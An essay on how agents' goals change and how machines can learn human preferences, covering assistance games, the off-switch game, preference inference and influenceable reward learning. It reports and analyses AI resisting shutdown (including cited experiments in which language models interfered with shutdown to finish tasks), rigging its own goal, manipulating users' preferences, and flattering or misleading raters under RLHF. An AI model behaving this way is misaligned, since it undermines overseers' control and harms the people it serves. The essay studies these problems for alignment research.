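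*Bounded Rationality, Ambiguity, and the Engineering of Choice* opens with a student who asked, after one of March's lectures, whether the procedures of decision theory might make people's decisions worse. March defended the procedures by citing clients' willingness to pay for them and theorems proving a procedure superior when the situation is correctly specified. He was more confident that the question was reasonable than that his answer was. People with unsettled goals would find it hard to specify their situation correctly, because the specification would have to include what they want.

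March thought that before making a goal precise, an agent should weigh the benefits of clarity against the drawbacks. Suppose the director of a new research institute decides to judge its work by the number of papers published. The staff now know what to do, but the count leaves out much of what the director hoped for, rewards splitting one good paper into three, and gives everybody a reason to stop asking what else the institute could be for. A vague goal like "good work" lets the staff find out what good work is in their field, but also makes bad work easier to excuse.

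The last of these drawbacks matters most here, since it concerns goals that don't exist yet. In *March and the pursuit of organizational intelligence*, Ocasio, Rhee and Boynton (2020) find that a common theme of March's career is that organisations need "sensible foolishness" as well as rational procedures, because their goals are unstable and inconsistent. Foolishness means doing things that one's present goals don't justify, partly to find out whether one should have other goals. This is plausible, but it leaves open which foolish things to try and how to tell afterwards whether a new goal is an improvement.

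### A manager who learns to like labour

Michael Cohen and Robert Axelrod gave a precise example of a useful change in goals in *Coping with Complexity* (1984). A factory manager divides a fixed number of hours between production and maintenance. She believes that x hours of production give an output of

bx − x²

and she estimates b from her results. Unknown to her, thieves take a fixed amount from every round's output. Let b be 100 and the theft 800, so that the true output is 100x − x² − 800. The theft is the same whatever she does, so it shouldn't affect her choice. The best choice is 50 hours, with an output of 1,700.

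But her model does not include theft, so she attributes the loss to production labour. If she starts with 20 hours, she gets 800 and concludes that b is 60. With that estimate, 30 hours seems best. Choosing 30 hours gives her a higher estimate, and the process repeats until she settles at 40 hours and an output of 1,600. Her model predicts exactly that output, so she has no reason to suspect that she could do better.

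Cohen and Axelrod then let her care about production labour for its own sake. Her utility becomes output plus wx, where w starts at zero and changes after each round by

(change in hours ÷ hours) × (surprise ÷ hours)

The surprise is the difference between the utility she got and the utility she expected. When she goes from 20 to 30 hours, she expects an output of 900 and gets 1,300, so w rises by (10/30) × (400/30), or about 4.4. She comes to like the activity more because she did more of it and it went better than expected. If she had cut her hours, the change in hours and the surprise would both have been negative, so w would still have risen. After several rounds w is about 6, and she settles at about 43.9 hours with an output of 1,663. With her new taste, she has recovered nearly two thirds of what she was losing because of her false belief.

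They judge the result by output alone, because a manager who enjoys labour would trivially do well if her enjoyment counted. The advantage holds for many starting points but not all, and depends on the size of the theft relative to her first choice of hours. If she first chose an absurd 200 hours, for example, w would rise to about 41 and her output would end up just under 1,500.

A taste acquired in this way can also persist after it stops being useful. Suppose the thefts stop once she has settled. She soon estimates b correctly, but w stays at 6, so she chooses 53 hours and gets 2,491. A manager who had never acquired the taste would choose 50 hours and get 2,500. Day (1986), in *Endogenous preferences and adaptive economizing*, describes the general danger that each step can be locally best while the agent's internal state drifts until its behaviour stops being good or even becomes bad.

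The manager could also have corrected her belief. Two rounds with different hours would be enough to work out both b and the theft, if she realized there were two unknowns. Changing her taste is a second-best remedy, but it doesn't require her to know what is wrong with her model. So the example shows that fixed preferences can handicap an agent with wrong beliefs, but not that her deepest goal was unsettled, because Cohen and Axelrod knew from the start that output was what mattered.

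### Creatures without a library of goals

Elijah Millgram thinks people face a harder problem, in which nobody knows beforehand what will matter. In *Serial Hyperspecializers, and How They Think* (2006), he treats human beings as the solution to a design problem and asks how a creature that solved it would have to reason.

His argument begins by contrasting specialised species with weedy ones. A specialised species, such as a migrating bird whose legs suit its marsh and whose urges suit its journey, exploits one ecological niche very well but dies out if that niche disappears. Weedy species spread through many niches but fit none of them closely. A designer could combine the advantages of both by leaving the body unspecialised and changing the behaviour to suit each niche.

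One way to do this would be to give each creature a library of programs. At birth, the creature would identify its surroundings, load the matching program, such as one for fishing or herding yaks, and run it until death. Millgram calls this creature Piltdown Man, after the hoax about a human ancestor that never existed. If natural selection or slow cultural change produces the library, it will contain programs only for niches that have lasted a long time, such as farming and trading, and not for newer ones, such as shipping frozen cattle embryos by courier.

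The more ambitious design is a creature that can write itself a new program several times in its lifetime. This lets it occupy niches that are new and may not last. Millgram calls such creatures serial hyperspecialisers and thinks people roughly approximate them.

A program for a niche includes goals and standards, such as what counts as a good embryo or a good client. If the niche is new, no earlier process can have stored the right ones, so the creature has to work them out by exploring. It can't judge its explorations by standards it hasn't developed yet, so it needs signals that work in almost any niche.

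Millgram finds several of these signals in people. Pleasure and displeasure indicate roughly whether one's life has been getting better or worse, and they fade when it levels off. Interest and boredom direct attention to what might be worth exploring. Frustration suggests trying something else, and elation at being able to do something suggests staying with it. An agent generalises from repeated signals about what to pursue, which Millgram calls practical induction. A photographer who is always awkward with her models, but finds that hours pass quickly when she animates clay figures, may conclude that she should work with clay.

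Such an agent will often have values it can't put on one scale. Millgram describes someone who divides her time between medical journalism, art installations and a house in a small town. Each activity has its own measures of success, such as the standing of her clients or of the exhibitions that invite her, and none of them determines whether a survey article is worth more than an installation. She can still move time from an activity that keeps going badly to another. Unlike Levi's way of handling gaps in a ranking, hers doesn't require a list of admissible weightings.

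Changes in the photographer's goals expose her to losses that gaps in her preferences alone would not. If she buys a camera for $1,000 and sells it for $400 once she is bored, she has lost $600. Remembering her earlier comparisons, as in Sami Petersen's rule, wouldn't help, because she no longer accepts them. Whether the sale was a mistake depends on which of her standards one uses, and by her new ones it may be a good deal.

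The argument from new niches to unstored goals seems sound, but it applies to people only if they fit the description. Millgram's evidence that they do is mostly familiar experience and cases like that of the workers who made slide rules. Some of them learned another trade, and the rest, he says, had dead-end lives. He concedes that people lose flexibility as they age, and that keeping to a fixed program may serve people better in poor or war-torn societies. He also grants that a useful design need not be rational for the creature that has it. People who overrate their own looks and driving may be better off for it, but that doesn't make their opinions reasonable. The case that practical induction is rational has to be made from the point of view of the person deliberating, and Millgram makes it elsewhere.

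### Pleasure as evidence

*Pleasure in Practical Reasoning*, an earlier paper (Millgram 1993), contains part of that case. It describes Michelle, who looked after office plants and tried to save a nearly leafless tree because replacing it would have been expensive. She found the work thrilling and came to want to care for living things for its own sake. Pat, a dancer who waited tables, lost one job after another and cried constantly until she concluded that she was doing the wrong thing.

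A hedonist would say that both women wanted pleasure all along and merely learned how to get it. Millgram answers by comparing pleasure to conviction. Someone who sees milk in the refrigerator feels convinced that there is milk. Inquiry usually leaves people more convinced, but conviction isn't its aim. A person who wanted only to feel convinced could spend her time with persuasive salesmen. He argues that pleasure is likewise a judgement that what one is experiencing is desirable. Like the evidence of one's eyes, that judgement can be wrong, as it is for a drug addict.

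John Wentworth and David Lorell reached a similar position in *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges the Is-Ought Gap* (2024). They treat the brain's reward signal as evidence about a person's values, which the person doesn't know directly. On this view, someone who learns that a drug triggers the signal needn't conclude that the drug is valuable. She knows why the signal occurred, so she can't treat it as evidence of the drug's value, just as she can't use a thermometer held over a flame to judge the weather.

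Wentworth and Lorell take the evidence to be about the person's own values, so she resembles the newcomer who doesn't know whether she likes fermented fish. Millgram takes it to be about what is desirable, and he denies that the standard for desirability has to be among the goals she already has. His account fits new niches better, but if pleasure tracks changes in welfare, and can track them wrongly, something must determine what her welfare is. He gives no general account of that, which makes it hard to say when the signals are corrupt.

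In *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, Sara Aronowitz argues that a reinforcement learner's values show in how it divides up the possibilities, as well as in the rewards it gets from outcomes and its estimates of how much reward each action will bring. A forager whose only category is "mushroom" can't value one kind of mushroom above another, whatever rewards it gets. Once it has separate categories for two kinds, it can learn to treat them differently. So an agent may have to change its concepts before it can discover certain preferences, and those changes can be harder to undo than a wrong reward estimate is to correct.

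### When the concepts change

The theorem on refining one's values covers the easy case, in which a better theory splits an old category. Sometimes a better theory drops the old categories altogether. For example, a physician might aim to keep his patients' four humours in balance. Once he accepts modern medicine, which has no humours, no state of a patient's body counts as success or failure by that aim. He can probably work out a new aim, because he also wanted his patients to be well, but a program whose only goal was a score for the balance of humours would have no other goal to work from.

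Peter de Blanc described this problem in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). If an agent replaces its model of the world, its utility function is undefined on the new model's states, and the agent can't plan until it has a new function. De Blanc explored ways to construct one by matching each new state to the old state, or mixture of old states, that behaves most like it.

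A simplified version shows what this involves. Suppose the program that advises Ines knows only "in pain", worth 0, and "free of pain", worth 1. A patient who is free of pain today has a 0.9 chance of being free of it tomorrow, and a patient in pain has a 0.1 chance. A better model adds a third state, "sedated", from which the chance is 0.5. An equal mixture of the old states predicts the same:

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5

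So the program treats sedation as half of each and gives it a utility of 0.5, based only on how long sedation keeps the pain away. Ines may care much more about being awake to talk to her daughter, which the old model did not include. Matching the models gives the program a coherent objective again, but neither model can show whether it is the right one.

This is a worse problem for a designer than an unknown number. In the earlier examples, Ines could in principle have said what living with her pain was worth. But no one could have stated the utility of a state that no one had thought of, and even a perfect record of her preferences over the old states would not determine it.

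### The search for a fixed higher goal

The usual reply to these examples is that each agent had a higher goal that never changed. The factory manager wanted output, the physician wanted healthy patients, and Michelle wanted a satisfying life. Only their opinions about how to achieve these goals changed. Strohmaier and Messerli, in *Preference Change* (2023), note that one could defend traditional decision theory this way, by arguing that only our information ever changes. They reject this defence and hold that fundamental preferences, on which a person's other preferences rest, sometimes change too. They also count it as a preference change when someone who had no preference between two films comes to have one.

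The reply is correct for the factory, because output can be stated as the goal before the first round and is definite enough to determine whether 40 hours are better than 50. If some higher goal met both conditions for every agent, the economist's model would hold, so the candidates are worth examining.

Biological fitness can be stated beforehand, but it seldom guides anyone. It may explain why people feel pleasure and boredom, but Millgram points out that a person can learn from experience that her own reproduction, or even her survival, doesn't matter much to her. In *Niche construction, adaptive preferences, and the differences between fitness and utility*, Schulz (2014) examines two ways of improving the fit between an agent and the world, changing the world and changing what one wants, and argues from them that an organism's fitness is different from an agent's utility.

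Health looks more promising, but Millgram asks what counts as restoring a patient's health after a mastectomy. An office worker and a photographer who has to lift heavy equipment may need different operations. A concept of health general enough to apply to both of them doesn't determine which operation to perform. A concept specific enough to do so belongs to a particular way of life, and a person can come to reject it, as the French Decadents did when they decided that health was undesirable. This dilemma seems slightly overstated, since even the general concept rules out most of what a surgeon could do, but it does show that choosing among the remaining operations requires some other basis.

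Millgram argues that a common measure of goals, such as pleasure or strength of desire, can't settle every choice, because people sometimes have to choose the measure itself. Similarly, when a country replaced gold coins with dollar bills, its reason can't have been that it would then have more gold coins, or more dollar bills. A further measure for comparing measures would raise the same question of how to choose it.

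An engineer might object that the signals themselves are the fixed goal. A reinforcement learner's estimates change constantly while its reward function stays the same, and perhaps people are built like that. One test is to offer the agent a device that holds the signal at its maximum and does nothing else. An agent whose goal is the signal has every reason to accept, but one that uses the signal as evidence would refuse, because the device would make the signal uninformative. Many people say they would refuse, which suggests that the signal is not their goal. The engineer can amend the goal to "the signal, under normal conditions", but then he has to specify which conditions are normal, and a creature that moves into new niches will keep meeting conditions he hasn't covered.

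The last candidate, which is always available, is that the agent wants whatever it would want after exploring well. This goal can settle some choices, because it favors staying alive, keeping options open and trying things out. But suppose the photographer could spend the next two years either working with clay or attending law school, and would come to endorse whichever she chose. The goal can't settle this choice, for the same reason that Nadia's two possible futures gave her no unknown ranking to discover. One could write down a utility function over whole lives that fits everything the photographer goes on to do, as one could for a wind-up toy, but she couldn't consult it when she has to choose.

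So the reply works when the higher goal is specific, but in those cases the agent usually knew the goal already. To cover every agent that changes its goals, the reply has to make the higher goal so general that the agent still has much to work out. Millgram concludes that preference satisfaction can't measure how well such a creature's life goes, because its preferences are tools it made for a purpose and it is always an open question whether they are the right ones. The argument doesn't support so strong a conclusion. A preference that is open to revision can still be worth satisfying, just as a belief that might be false can still be worth acting on. The argument does count against treating the creature's current preferences as final.

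### Whether a machine could reason about its final goals

Wolfhart Totschnig argues in *Fully Autonomous AI* (2020) that a general AI may well modify its final goal as its understanding of the world develops. He disputes Omohundro's argument, which suggests that a capable machine would never reconsider its final goal because, judged by its current goal, a different one almost always looks like a mistake. Totschnig thinks this argument rests on the doubtful assumption that an agent's goals are separate from its understanding of the world.

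De Blanc's problem gives some support to this. A machine that has outgrown its old model can't judge a new goal by whether it serves the old one, because the old goal no longer assigns values to anything in the new model. Omohundro's conclusion follows when the machine's present goal is well defined for the options it is comparing. Otherwise, a desire to protect the goal doesn't determine what the machine should protect.

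Goals that suit human beings seem too complex to program in advance, so a machine would have to learn them. In *Superintelligence as Superethical* (2017), Steve Petersen (not the Sami Petersen who devised the rule for planning) argues that a machine that learns complex final goals must in effect reason about what its goals are. He adds that a very intelligent machine would find no sharp distinction between its own goals and those of others, so this reasoning might turn out to be ethical.

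A defender of fixed goals can accept that machines will reason this way but deny that it changes their final goals. The physician who gives up humours still cares about his patients and has found a better interpretation of what he cared about. The machine's designers could also give it a fixed rule for translating its goal into new concepts, and that rule would then be part of the goal. This is possible, but the rule has to be written before anyone knows what the new concepts will be, and the example of sedation shows that a reasonable rule can give an arbitrary answer, even if that answer is called an interpretation.

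Petersen's hopeful conclusion faces a different difficulty. A machine could understand that the line between its goals and Ines's is blurred and still have no reason to give hers any weight. Totschnig's argument also doesn't imply that a machine that revised its goal would end up with a better one by human standards. The designers of the program that advises Ines would presumably want her, not the program, to decide what an hour of sedation is worth, but she may never have thought about it.

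## Machines that learn their goal from people who may not know it

One way to let Ines set the value of sedation is to have the program learn it from her instead of starting with a number. Russell's proposal for machines that start out uncertain about human preferences works this way, but most of the theory assumes that the person could supply the value.

### The assistance game

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) turned the idea into a game, now usually called an assistance game. It has two players, a human and a robot, and a reward function with a parameter θ that represents the human's preferences. The value of θ is drawn at the start from a probability distribution that both players know, but only the human sees the value drawn. In every round, both players act, see what the other did, and receive the same reward, which depends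 on θ. The robot therefore has a reason to learn about θ from the human's actions, and the human has a reason to teach it.

The paper's title refers to inverse reinforcement learning, an older technique in which a program watches someone act, assumes the behaviour is close to optimal, and infers which rewards would explain it. This works badly if the program then adopts those rewards as its own, because a robot that watches a person get her morning coffee would learn to get coffee for itself instead of for her. The technique also ignores teaching, since a person making coffee as efficiently as possible won't stop to show the robot where she keeps the spare beans.

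An example about office supplies shows what teaching adds. Each paperclip is worth θ to the human and each staple 1 − θ, where θ lies between 0 and 1. She first makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52. If she ignored the robot, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04, rather than one of each, worth 1. But a robot that assumed she had chosen the most valuable pair would learn only that θ is above 0.5, and would make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If she instead makes one of each, she gives up 0.04 but signals that θ is close to 0.5. A robot that understands the signal then makes 50 of each, worth 50.

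To teach like this, she has to know θ fairly precisely. Someone with no idea whether she needs paperclips or staples might also make one of each, and the robot would mistake her ignorance for a considered preference for a mixture. Making fifty of each would be a sensible hedge, but she might do better if the robot waited until she had looked in her desk. The game excludes this case because it assumes that the human observes θ before she acts. The standard model required the designer to know the objective and write it into the machine, whereas the assistance game lets the machine start without knowing the objective by assuming that the principal knows it.

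Later versions tend to keep the assumption that the human knows her own preferences, even when they relax others. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), the human's preferences can differ from one round to the next, but she observes each round's preferences before she acts. The whole sequence is fixed before play begins, so nothing the assistant does can affect it.

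### When a machine should accept being switched off

A machine with a fixed goal has a reason to disable its off switch, because it can't achieve the goal while it is off. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked whether uncertainty about the goal removes that reason. Their robot can carry out some act, switch itself off, or propose the act and let the human decide.

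Let the act be worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and let switching off be worth 0. If the human knows which it is, she permits the good act and stops the bad one:

acting without asking: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2

deferring: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The robot gains 4 by deferring, because her decision gives it information it lacks. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a rational human is never worse than the alternatives, and is better whenever the robot thinks the act could turn out well or badly.

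People make mistakes, though. If the human makes the wrong decision at rate e, whether the act is good or bad, deferring is worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 + 0.4 × e × (−10) = 6 − 10e

This is more than 2 only if e is below 0.4. With an error rate of 0.5, her decision is no better than a coin toss, and the robot does better by going ahead.

A robot that is sure of the act's value is harder to control. If it is certain that the act is worth +10, deferring to a human with error rate e is worth 10 × (1 − e), which is less than 10 whenever e is above zero. The paper's example is a car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result for a human who first tells the robot some of her preferences, from which it estimates the rest. If she is only boundedly rational, the robot will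 leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about her preferences. Uncertainty alone isn't enough, as the example of the coin-tossing human shows.

Ignorance has a different effect from error. Suppose the human knows no more than the robot, so she too gives the act a 0.6 chance of being good for her. She will permit it, since its expected value is 2. Deferring to her is then also worth 2, so the robot gains nothing by asking, and it loses if asking takes any time. The robot's uncertainty is therefore a reason to defer only if the human knows something the robot doesn't. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), which recasts the problem in standard game theory, also assumes that the human knows the act's utility and the robot does not.

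The robot might do better by waiting. If the human would find out within a month whether the act suits her, and would then decide correctly, waiting is worth 6 minus the loss from a month's delay, which is better than acting now if that loss is below 4. The basic game doesn't include the option to wait. The figure of 6 is also meaningful only if she has a preference to discover.

### Reading preferences from choices

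To learn from what people do, a machine needs a model of how their preferences lead to choices. A very common one lets people make mistakes, but makes costly mistakes rarer than cheap ones. The probability that a person chooses option a is

P(a) = exp(αU(a)) / [sum of exp(αU(b)) over all available options b]

Here U is the person's utility function, and α measures how reliably she follows it. At α = 0 she picks at random, and as α grows she comes closer to always picking the best option.

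A cook with α = 1 who chooses between two sauces picks the one she prefers with probability 0.73 if she prefers it by 1 unit, and with probability 0.993 if she prefers it by 5 units. If a machine starts with equal probabilities that she prefers the first sauce by 1 unit or the second by 1 unit, and then sees her choose the first twice, it should assign a probability of 0.88 to her preferring the first.

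The model treats every departure from the best option as random noise. If the cook uses each sauce half the time, it rates the sauces as equally good. But she may not know which she prefers, may be unable to compare them, or may like one with fish and the other with meat.

Many departures from the best choice aren't random. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, mention a person who smokes every day and wishes to quit. Under the noisy-choice model, each cigarette would be further evidence that she prefers smoking. Their program also allows for two other explanations, false beliefs and temptation. It models temptation by making a reward's value fall steeply with delay at first and then level off. If a reward d days away counts for 1/(1 + d) of its value, $110 tomorrow counts as $55, so the person prefers $100 today. But $110 in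 31 days counts as $3.44 and $100 in 30 days counts as $3.23, so she prefers to wait for the $110. On the thirtieth day, the $100 is available immediately, and she takes it instead.

The program then analysed the choices of an agent that had eaten twice at a doughnut shop and once at a vegetarian café. A model without temptation infers a preference for doughnuts, but this program, which allows for temptation, gave a probability of 0.59 to a preference for the café. In a related experiment, Evans and colleagues showed 120 people the routes of diners who seemed to give in to temptation or to avoid it, and whose earlier trips suggested that they liked the café best. The participants rated the explanations involving temptation highest.

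The experiment usefully shows that the program reasons somewhat as people do, but it doesn't establish what the diner prefers. A probability of 0.59 is only slightly better than even, and the program reaches it by defining her preference as her utility before discounting. A diner might answer that she loves doughnuts and goes to the café out of guilt, and a program written on that basis could fit the same three meals.

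Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this problem is general. They split an agent into a reward function and a planner, which turns rewards into behaviour and contains all the agent's biases. Any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, because a planner can ignore the rewards and always produce that behaviour. So even someone who knew what Ines would do in every possible situation could not deduce from this what she wants.

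Choosing the simplest explanation, as a scientist normally would, fails here too. Suppose Ines refuses a risky operation. She may want to keep the use of her hand and choose well, or she may want to lose it and always do what is worst by her own standard. The second explanation is the first with two minus signs added, so it is hardly more complex. An even simpler explanation is that she wants nothing and just behaves as she does. Another is that her utility function, like the wind-up toy's, rewards whatever she does.

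Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the explanations people find reasonable are more complex than these, because a reasonable explanation has to say which biases a person has and how strong each one is. They cite a study in which irrelevant numbers influenced what people would pay, apparently more for chocolate than for wine, and a full account would have to include that difference. Their claim that reasonable explanations are more complex is a conjecture, and the results about simplicity depend on measuring it in a "reasonable" programming language. The basic result doesn't depend on the conjecture or on the choice of language.

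People still learn one another's preferences every day, and they often agree about what a third person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about what counts as rational and which desires are likely, and that they didn't get these assumptions from observation alone. A designer has to build similar assumptions into the machine. Even if the machine asks Ines what she wants, it needs an assumption about when her answers are accurate, because her answers are also behaviour. People's reports of their own values can change with the order of the questions.

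With suitable assumptions, people's choices can reveal a lot about their preferences. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, consider a doctor in an emergency room who must decide whether to treat patients for a heart attack. When the test results leave no doubt, any sensible doctor makes the same decision, so it reveals nothing about how she weighs a missed heart attack against an unnecessary treatment. Her decisions in unclear cases are more informative. If her threshold for treatment is a 20 per cent probability of a heart attack, she counts a missed heart attack as four times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. Halving the margin of error in an estimate of this threshold takes about twice as many observed decisions.

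Laidlaw and Russell extend the method to some doctors who decide badly, such as one who ignores part of the medical record but makes the best use of the rest. This partly answers Armstrong and Mindermann, but it assumes a particular kind of irrationality and an observer who knows the true probabilities. It also assumes that the doctor has a threshold. If she wavers between 15 and 25 per cent, as Ines did between 75 and 85, there may be no exact number to find.

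### Helping someone who is still learning

*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) drops the assumption that the person a robot helps already knows her preferences. A multi-armed bandit is a set of options that give random rewards, like slot machines with different unknown average payouts. In each round of the paper's version, the person suggests an option, the robot chooses that option or another, and the person experiences the reward. The robot sees her suggestions but never the rewards.

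The newcomer from the earlier example could use such a robot to book her lunches. If she knew her tastes and only occasionally made mistakes, the robot could easily help her by booking whichever place she had suggested most often. Compared with always booking the best place, its expected total loss would stay below some fixed limit however many lunches she ate.

The same rule can fail permanently if she is still learning. Suppose she always suggests the place that has been best so far, and the café reliably gives her 6. Her first dish of fermented fish is bad, although she would like the restaurant better on average. She suggests the café from then on, the robot books it, and each lunch there looks like further evidence that she prefers it. Chan and colleagues prove that a robot following this rule can get stuck this way with a learner.

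They also describe a robot that doesn't get stuck. It books each place at longer and longer intervals, and otherwise books her most frequent suggestion. As long as she most often suggests the place with the best average so far, the share of lunches at worse places shrinks towards zero.

In the off-switch game, the robot deferred to the human because she knew more about her preferences than it did, but this robot sometimes overrules her because she doesn't know them yet and can learn them from what it books. That is hard to object to when the worst outcome is a bad lunch. But a robot that wrongly assumed she was still learning her preferences would keep sending her to a restaurant she already knew she hated, and nobody would want it to arrange surgery on the same principle.

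How much the robot can help depends on what it can learn from her suggestions. Suppose each lunch is simply good or bad, and she suggests the same place again after a good one and a different place after a bad one. On her own she would do poorly, because she would leave even the best restaurant after one bad meal. But the robot can tell exactly how each lunch went from her next suggestion, so it can do as well as an ideal learner who experiences the rewards directly. A person who learns better on her own may be harder to help.

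Chan and colleagues tested this in simulations with four options, fifty rounds and rewards of either 0 or 1. When the robot had the right model of how the person learned, it raised the total reward of this simple strategy by 3.75. When it assumed that the person already knew her preferences, it lowered the total by 1.97. For a person who chose the best option so far nine times out of ten and otherwise picked at random, the gain was 2.13 and the loss was 3.95. In four of the five learning strategies they tried, a robot that assumed the person knew her preferences was worse than no robot.

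The robot could also do harm if it expected the wrong kind of learner. This matters because the people in these simulations followed simple rules that real people may not follow. The newcomer can still recognise a good lunch when she has one, and each place has a fixed average value to her. The same may not be true of Tom, because a year of composing might change his tastes.

### When learning changes what there is to learn

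A machine that learns people's preferences while acting on them may be able to affect what it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a child who asks a parent which career to pursue and adopts the answer as a goal. The banker's goal is easy to achieve and yields a reward of 10, while the doctor's yields 1. The child knows that the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". A child who wants to do well by whatever goal results will ask the mother, and so in effect choose the goal.

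Now add a penalty of 1 for asking the mother, whichever goal the child ends up with. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 that would follow from asking the father. Yet both goals count against it:

| | Ask the mother | Ask the father |
|---|---|---|
| Result by the banker's goal | 9 | 10 |
| Result by the doctor's goal | 0 | 1 |

The child gives up value by every standard it might adopt, in order to control which standard it adopts.

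Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the learner's actions can shift the goal it expects to end up with. They call a process uninfluenceable if facts outside the learner's control determine the goal, so that acting can only reveal it. For example, a machine that learns its goal by asking one of two parents can't influence the goal if the parents are sure to agree. Some processes are neither riggable nor uninfluenceable. Suppose a coin toss decides which side a chess program plays and gives it the goal of making that side win. If the program can swap the two goals before the toss, each remains equally likely, but the program then always has to make its opponent win. It will swap them because losing on purpose is easy.

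They also trained simple programs on a version of the career problem. When both parents would say "doctor", the program avoided asking. As long as it hadn't asked, its rules gave each goal a weight of one half, so it pursued the banker's money. It scored 4.9 by its own calculation, but −0.1 by the goal that either parent would have given it.

Their remedy is to tie the goal to something the machine can't affect. For example, the machine could aim at whatever Ines would have written down in an hour's time if nobody had switched it on. It could still talk her into writing something else, but it would learn nothing from that about what she would have written otherwise. This works if there is an answer, but on a question she has never considered, such as the value of sedation, Ines might have written nothing. And if she could have worked out an answer with the machine's help, the instruction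 excludes that answer.

Whether a process is uninfluenceable therefore depends on the principal as well as the machine. Ines might accept sedation if the program asked after a painful night, but refuse if it asked after a visit from her daughter. If she has a settled preference, one of these answers is a mistake, and the program should ask when she is likely to be accurate. If she forms her preference in answering, the program chooses it by choosing when to ask, just as the child chooses a career by choosing a parent.

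In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) ask what a machine should aim at when it can change the preferences of the people it serves. In one of their examples, Bob doesn't want a recommendation system to show him conspiracy theories, but if it does, he will become a conspiracy theorist and want more of them. Each showing is worth −100 by his original preferences and +100 by his later ones. If leaving him alone is worth 0, a system that maximizes the sum of Bob's evaluations at the time of each showing will convert him, because three showings total −100 + 100 + 100 = 100.

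They compare eight possible objectives and find a defect in each:

| Whose evaluation counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | The machine gains by making people easier to please |
| The person's at the end | It can ignore every earlier objection |
| The person's at the start | It may stop people from changing their minds |
| The one the person would have had at each moment without the machine | It gives up on improving people's preferences, and may still change them badly |
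| The person's at each moment, but the machine may not alter how preferences develop | It may have almost nothing it is allowed to do |
| The person's now, looking only one step ahead | It may rely on clickbait, and it can't plan |
| One that the designers select as correct | The designers have to know which one that is |
| Every one the person could come to have, none of which may be worse off than if the machine did nothing | Doing nothing may be the only option left |

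Witsenhausen's planning committee had similar trouble. Its "assumed permanence" procedure relied on present opinion, and his hindsight criterion relied on the final one.

A machine that relies on someone's initial preferences can still have a reason to change them. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life once he had it. A machine that serves his initial preferences pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though he rates each period as a poet at −10.

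They argue that several current methods resemble objectives in the table. Recommendation systems that learn to maximise clicks over time roughly follow the first objective. Reinforcement learning from human feedback can resemble the second, because a person judges a response after reading it, so a language model may do better by flattering or misleading that person. These comparisons are approximate, and the examples are small models built to expose the defects. Even so, they show that "satisfy the person's preferences" doesn't define a single objective if the machine can affect those preferences.

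The last objective in the table is the most cautious, which is appealing when nobody can say which preferences are right. In Bob's case it permits only inaction, which seems correct. But it would also prevent a tutor from teaching a bored pupil to love mathematics if the pupil's present self would rate the lessons below doing nothing. Doing nothing is also less neutral than it sounds, because advertisers and friends will go on shaping the pupil's tastes whether or not the machine does.

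In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) suggest that machines should also take account of people's preferences about how their preferences form. Bob might accept a change of mind that comes from good evidence and reject one that comes from weeks of repetition. This gives a machine more information than his tastes at any one time. But Bob may be as unsure about these preferences as about his others, and a system that can change what he believes may also be able to change what he accepts as good evidence.

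### Learning several rankings at once

The designs so far have the machine look for a single ranking, even when it is uncertain which one is right. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Alessio Benavoli, Alessandro Facchini and Marco Zaffalon argue that this is a mistake when people have gaps in their preferences. The comparisons that companies use to train language models hide these gaps, because people have to pick one response.

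Suppose someone shows Clara the Fabergé egg and the wedding album every week and makes her pick one. Since she can't compare them, she may take the egg one week and the album the next. A machine built on the assumption that she can rank all her options will treat the reversal as an error. Benavoli and colleagues prove that a person forced to choose between options she can't compare will look boundedly rational to a machine that learns from her choices.

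In the off-switch game, if the machine infers from Clara's reversals that she is wrong half the time, it values deferring to her at 6 − 10 × 0.5 = 1 and acting without asking at 2. It would stop consulting her although she had made no mistakes. A more careful machine would limit the damage by estimating her error rate separately for different kinds of decision, but it would still treat the choice between the egg and the album as a question that Clara keeps getting wrong.

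Benavoli and colleagues conclude that the machine has to give up the assumption of completeness. It can keep a set of utility functions instead of one, and attribute a preference to Clara only where they all agree. In one function, the egg might be worth $500 more than the album, and in another $500 less, but both put the egg plus a dollar above the egg alone. The machine can then predict that she will accept a free dollar without predicting whether she will choose the egg or the album. Benavoli and colleagues also want the machine to represent its uncertainty explicitly, rather than produce a single best guess as ordinary neural networks do.

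This is more faithful to Clara than an average would be, and the machine doesn't have to put the two functions on a common scale. But it doesn't settle what the machine should do next. If Clara has a hidden preference, the machine should help her discover it, perhaps by giving her a week to listen to the album. Her answers may not show whether she has one, so the machine needs other evidence to decide whether further questions are worth her time.

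In the paper's last proposal, Benavoli and colleagues would give shutdown instructions absolute priority, so that no amount of success at a task could make up for disobeying one. They cite experiments in which several language models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes interfered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. They also build on a proof by Thornley that a machine discriminating enough to be useful will often have a preference about whether its shutdown button is pressed, and will then try to cause or prevent the pressing accordingly.

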